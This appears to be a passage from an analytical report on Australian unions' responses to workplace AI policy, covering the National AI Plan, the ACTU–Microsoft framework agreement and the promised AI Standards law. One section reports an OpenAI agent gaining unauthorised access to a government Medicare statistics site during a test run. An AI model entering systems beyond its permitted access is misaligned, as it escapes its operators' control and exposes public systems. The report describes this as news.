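The Commission asked whether earlier consultation would need an exception for emergencies. An exception may be unnecessary, because past rulings accept that employers can consult less on a short-term change in unexpected circumstances. An employer could rely on those rulings after a sudden computer failure, but rarely when introducing a planned AI system.

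Employers also argue that existing law makes new rules unnecessary, as the business leader Bran Black did in 2024. According to Sugue, Donnelly disagreed at the Senate inquiry in 2026, saying that existing workplace rules did not adequately protect workers from job losses, surveillance or the use of their work to train AI without proper consent.

Mitchell gave employers some support on this point by describing Australian workers' existing rights as "strong" in the February 2026 notice. The ACTU can reconcile the two statements by saying that workers have a strong right to be consulted but little right to affect the result. Employers could accept this and still oppose the new agreements, because they want to keep the final say.

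## What have governments and companies agreed to, and what do critics say?

Since December 2025, the federal government has published a national AI plan and promised a law on AI safety, and Microsoft has signed an agreement with the ACTU. Mitchell welcomed all three and signed the Microsoft agreement. As far as the published terms show, none has yet given workers a new legal right over how their employer uses AI.

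### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, and Mitchell responded the same day. In the ACTU's *AI Plan puts workers at the centre* (2025), he said the plan "has workers' rights at its heart". He welcomed what he called commitments to keep workplace laws fit for purpose, to have employers consult workers meaningfully about AI, and to train workers.

The wording of the plan gives Mitchell some support. In their foreword to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), the ministers Ayres and Charlton listed protecting workplace rights among their measures of success. They committed the government to "a consultative approach to AI adoption in the workplace" and to bringing unions and business together. The government also wrote in the plan that workers "must share fairly" in any productivity gains, that it needed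 to ensure workplace rights were fit for purpose, and that it would keep laws under "ongoing review and adaptation".

Mitchell's summary makes the plan sound firmer than it is. A "consultative approach" could mean a legal duty on employers to consult before they decide, or just regular meetings between ministers, unions and business groups. A government can also review a law without changing it. The plan carries a disclaimer that it does not indicate commitment "to a particular course of action". Such disclaimers are common in official publications and don't show bad faith, but the plan does not legally bind employers.

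The Australian Government came closer to Mitchell's wording in its response to the 2024 Senate committee. It supported consultation and training so that workers "have a meaningful say", but only as an aim.

"At its heart" also overstates the priority the plan gives to supporting and training Australians, which is one of nine actions. The first three are about infrastructure, Australian AI companies and investment.

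The biggest gap for the ACTU, which had asked for a national Artificial Intelligence Act in July, was legislation. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) wrote in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* that the government had made "a major reversal" by dropping mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and relying mostly on existing law. Dudley-Nicholson, in *Unions reach deal with tech giant on AI and workers*, included recruitment among the high-risk areas left without dedicated laws. Information Age traced the government's decision to advice from the Productivity Commission, the ACTU's opponent in the 2018 superannuation dispute.

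Mitchell did not mention the missing law in his statement. He put some hope in a new AI Safety Institute, which he said would help ensure that products complied with Australian law "before being placed on the market". That sounds like a bigger job than the one Goldenfein and colleagues described. In their account, the $30 million institute sits inside the Industry Department and helps to manage particular harms.

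Bran Black of the Business Council responded to the plan by repeating his view that existing law was enough, according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*. Black can accept a promise to keep workplace rights "fit for purpose" because he thinks they already are, and so can Mitchell, who thinks they need strengthening. Mitchell may have praised the vague passages as commitments so that unions could hold the government to them later. The government kept its commitment to bring the parties together by setting up the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum the following April.

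### The Microsoft agreement

On 15 January 2026 the ACTU and Microsoft Australia announced a Framework Agreement on AI at work. Mitchell signed it for the ACTU. Microsoft gave his title as Acting Secretary, so he was presumably standing in for McManus. His signature is better evidence that he was involved than a press quotation would be, but it does not show that he negotiated the terms.

The announcement also covered a separate memorandum of understanding about Microsoft's own employees in Australia. According to the ACTU's *Australian Unions and Microsoft sign agreement on Workers’ Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum recognises their right to join a union and have the union represent them, and affirms the rights of workplace delegates. The unions involved were the Australian Services Union, Professionals Australia and the shop workers' union. The ACTU said it had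 also signed the memorandum, but Microsoft named only the three unions.

Australian law already protects union membership, so the memorandum probably matters most as a public sign that Microsoft will deal with unions. Mitchell said no other global technology company operating in Australia had made such commitments.

The Framework Agreement extends beyond Microsoft's own staff. Its three priorities are:

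- **Information and learning:** Microsoft's experts will run sessions on AI for unions and workers, and the company will develop training for union leaders and staff with the ACTU Institute.
- **Workers' input:** Microsoft will create channels for workers to describe their experiences and concerns, to inform how it designs and deploys AI.
- **Policy and skills:** the two organisations will look for common ground on AI policy and ways to expand retraining.

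They also planned to choose industries for pilot projects within a year, and agreed to consult each other in good faith if a dispute arises. Microsoft called the agreement "a statement of shared intent", and Dudley-Nicholson reported that it is not legally binding.

Microsoft's deal with the ACTU is very different from the AI Implementation Agreements that Mitchell called for in 2025, which would give each employer obligations to its own workforce. Microsoft is mainly a supplier here, so a bank that buys its software takes on no obligations under the deal. Neither Microsoft nor the ACTU mentioned job security when they announced it. The training is the closest match to what the ACTU had asked for.

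A deal with a supplier could still affect many workplaces. For example, if workers persuaded Microsoft to switch off a monitoring feature by default, the change would reach thousands of them. But the announced terms don't oblige Microsoft to act on what workers tell it.

The terms on creative work are also limited. Microsoft pledged to respect the rights of creative and media workers, but neither side's announcement mentioned paying them. A month earlier, Mitchell had accused large technology companies of stealing these workers' output "with no payment".

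The harshest criticism came from the World Socialist Web Site, a revolutionary socialist outlet that opposes both the Labor Party and the established unions. In *Australian unions strike deal with Microsoft to oversee AI transformation*, Scott (2026) argued that the agreement was designed to legitimise replacing jobs with AI on a wide scale. He pointed out that it sets no limit on job cuts and lets Microsoft's executives decide where to use AI and which roles to automate. He expected the channels for workers' input to draw staff into designing the systems that would replace them.

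Scott is right that the announced terms contain no limit on job cuts, but his evidence that such deals lead to cuts is weaker. Microsoft made a neutrality agreement with an American union in 2022 and formed an AI partnership with the main American union federation in 2023. By Scott's count, it cut almost 30,000 jobs worldwide in three years, and he called the union deals the mechanism for this. But the order of events does not show that the deals caused the cuts or made them easier, and technology companies without such deals also cut many jobs in those years. Scott acknowledged that Microsoft had not openly linked its cuts to AI. His figures do show that a company can work with unions and still cut many jobs.

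He also predicted that union leaders would suppress opposition to AI and join Microsoft in lobbying for rules that suited business. The ACTU's conduct since then doesn't fit that prediction very well. Six weeks after the signing, it threatened a coordinated response to employers who failed to consult, and in November it supported mandatory rules and penalties for AI companies.

There is no known direct reply from Mitchell to Scott. When he announced the deal, Mitchell asked other large employers to take "a similar collaborative approach". Scott rejects collaboration altogether. He wants workers' committees independent of the unions and public ownership of the technology companies, so better terms would probably not have satisfied him.

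### Australian-controlled AI

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national AI framework to address copyright, education, the workforce and energy. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) reported criticism from within his party.

On 1 October, the ACTU published the *Joint Statement on Sovereign AI Capability in Australia* with three AI research groups: the University of New South Wales AI Institute, Adelaide University's Australian Institute for Machine Learning, and the Kingston AI Group. They asked the government to coordinate investment in AI developed in Australia. "Sovereign" capability meant that Australia could build, adapt, test and run AI systems on computing and data infrastructure that Australians own or control, even if foreign companies cut off access. They also wanted the economic value to stay in Australia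 and workers to get a fair share of it.

The statement commits the government to nothing, and it is unclear what part Mitchell had in it. It is in slight tension with the Microsoft deal, because the ACTU also wants Australia to rely less on large American technology companies. The two positions are compatible if unions want a say over foreign AI now and local alternatives later, but Australian ownership alone would not stop employers from using AI to cut jobs.

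### The Medicare breach and the AI Standards

A security incident pushed the government towards legislation. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a government website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The technology publisher Sean Mitchell (2026) reported in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent got in while researching public spending on medicines during a test run. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had reached patients' personal details. In late September, investigators were still working out the full extent of the agent's activity.

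Much of the anger was about the delay. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Donnelly later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company "could not even be bothered to send an email to the right address", Sugue reported. OpenAI may not have been responsible for all of the delay. Information Age (2026) reported in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra too.

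The government commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November Albanese announced AI Standards legislation and a regulator to enforce it. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the law would apply to all "frontier" AI companies operating in Australia, meaning the developers of the most advanced models. They would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
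- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

Companies that failed to comply would face significant penalties. Albanese also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was that the government consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. Another was that it consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. The government has agreed only to consider these two measures and could still decide against them.

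The rules are not yet binding. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the government expected to legislate in early 2027 and had not specified the civil penalties.

Mitchell welcomed the announcement the day it was made and congratulated the Prime Minister on "decisive action". In the ACTU's statement, he said unions had campaigned for more regulation since 2024, and that the breach showed "we can't trust these large AI companies to do the right thing". The breach explains the timing better than the unions' campaign does. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, described the regulator as a response to the breach.

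The breach is good evidence for part of Mitchell's case, though it shows little about how employers use AI. When a company discloses a break-in months late, the government has a strong reason to require prompt reporting, and when an AI agent enters a government system during a test, it has a reason to want independent checks.

The law as announced has the same limit. Buying an AI system to schedule shifts or screen job applicants would not make an employer a frontier developer. The government's position has changed considerably since December 2025, when it ruled out a dedicated AI law, but the rules it has promised are for the companies that build the most powerful models. The guardrails it dropped were for high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

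The ACTU acknowledged that protections were also needed when companies deploy AI. It noted that on the day of the announcement Qantas had said it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it accelerated its use of AI, and also mentioned job losses at NAB, ANZ and Canva. The announced standards would not have stopped Qantas or made it consult its staff earlier. Days before, Donnelly had asked for a regulator with powers over AI in workplaces, a different job from checking the safety of frontier models.

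The ACTU also wants Australia to have regulatory protections in place before it allows AI companies to carry out frontier training, the process of building the most advanced models, on its soil. Donnelly put this to the inquiry in early November, and the ACTU repeated it in its response to Albanese. This demand gives unions some bargaining power if American developers want to use Australian data centres. Albanese promised standards for companies operating in the country, but he does not appear to have promised to hold back training until the law is in force.

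### The draft guide and the parliamentary report

Two days after Albanese's announcement, the Greens, a left-wing party in the federal parliament, criticised a draft guide on AI at work, saying that a voluntary guide would leave workers without enforceable rights. This is a fair objection to relying on a guide alone, since an employer could ignore it without penalty. But workers would still have some rights, because the duty to consult in awards and enterprise agreements would still apply. A guide might also help a willing employer who doesn't know how to consult staff about AI.

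It is unclear who drafted the guide or whether the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, on which Mitchell sits, was involved. There is no known ACTU response to the guide. The Greens' objection resembles the ACTU's own argument for enforceable agreements, so the ACTU would find it hard to defend the guide as a substitute for legislation, though it could accept a guide as a first step.

Later in November, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the inquiry that had heard from Donnelly, published its final report. It made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Witnesses had told the committee that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them. The committee recommended that the government encourage earlier and genuine consultation, before AI tools go live in a workplace. It also wanted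 the government to work with unions and industry so that businesses and workers gain from higher productivity. It supported payment for creators when companies train AI on their work, with penalties for companies that don't comply.

The committee's proposal on creative work is firmer than anything Microsoft announced in January. The committee also agreed with the ACTU that employers should consult workers sooner, but it recommended encouraging them to do so, which would not change their legal duty. The government has not yet decided which recommendations to adopt.
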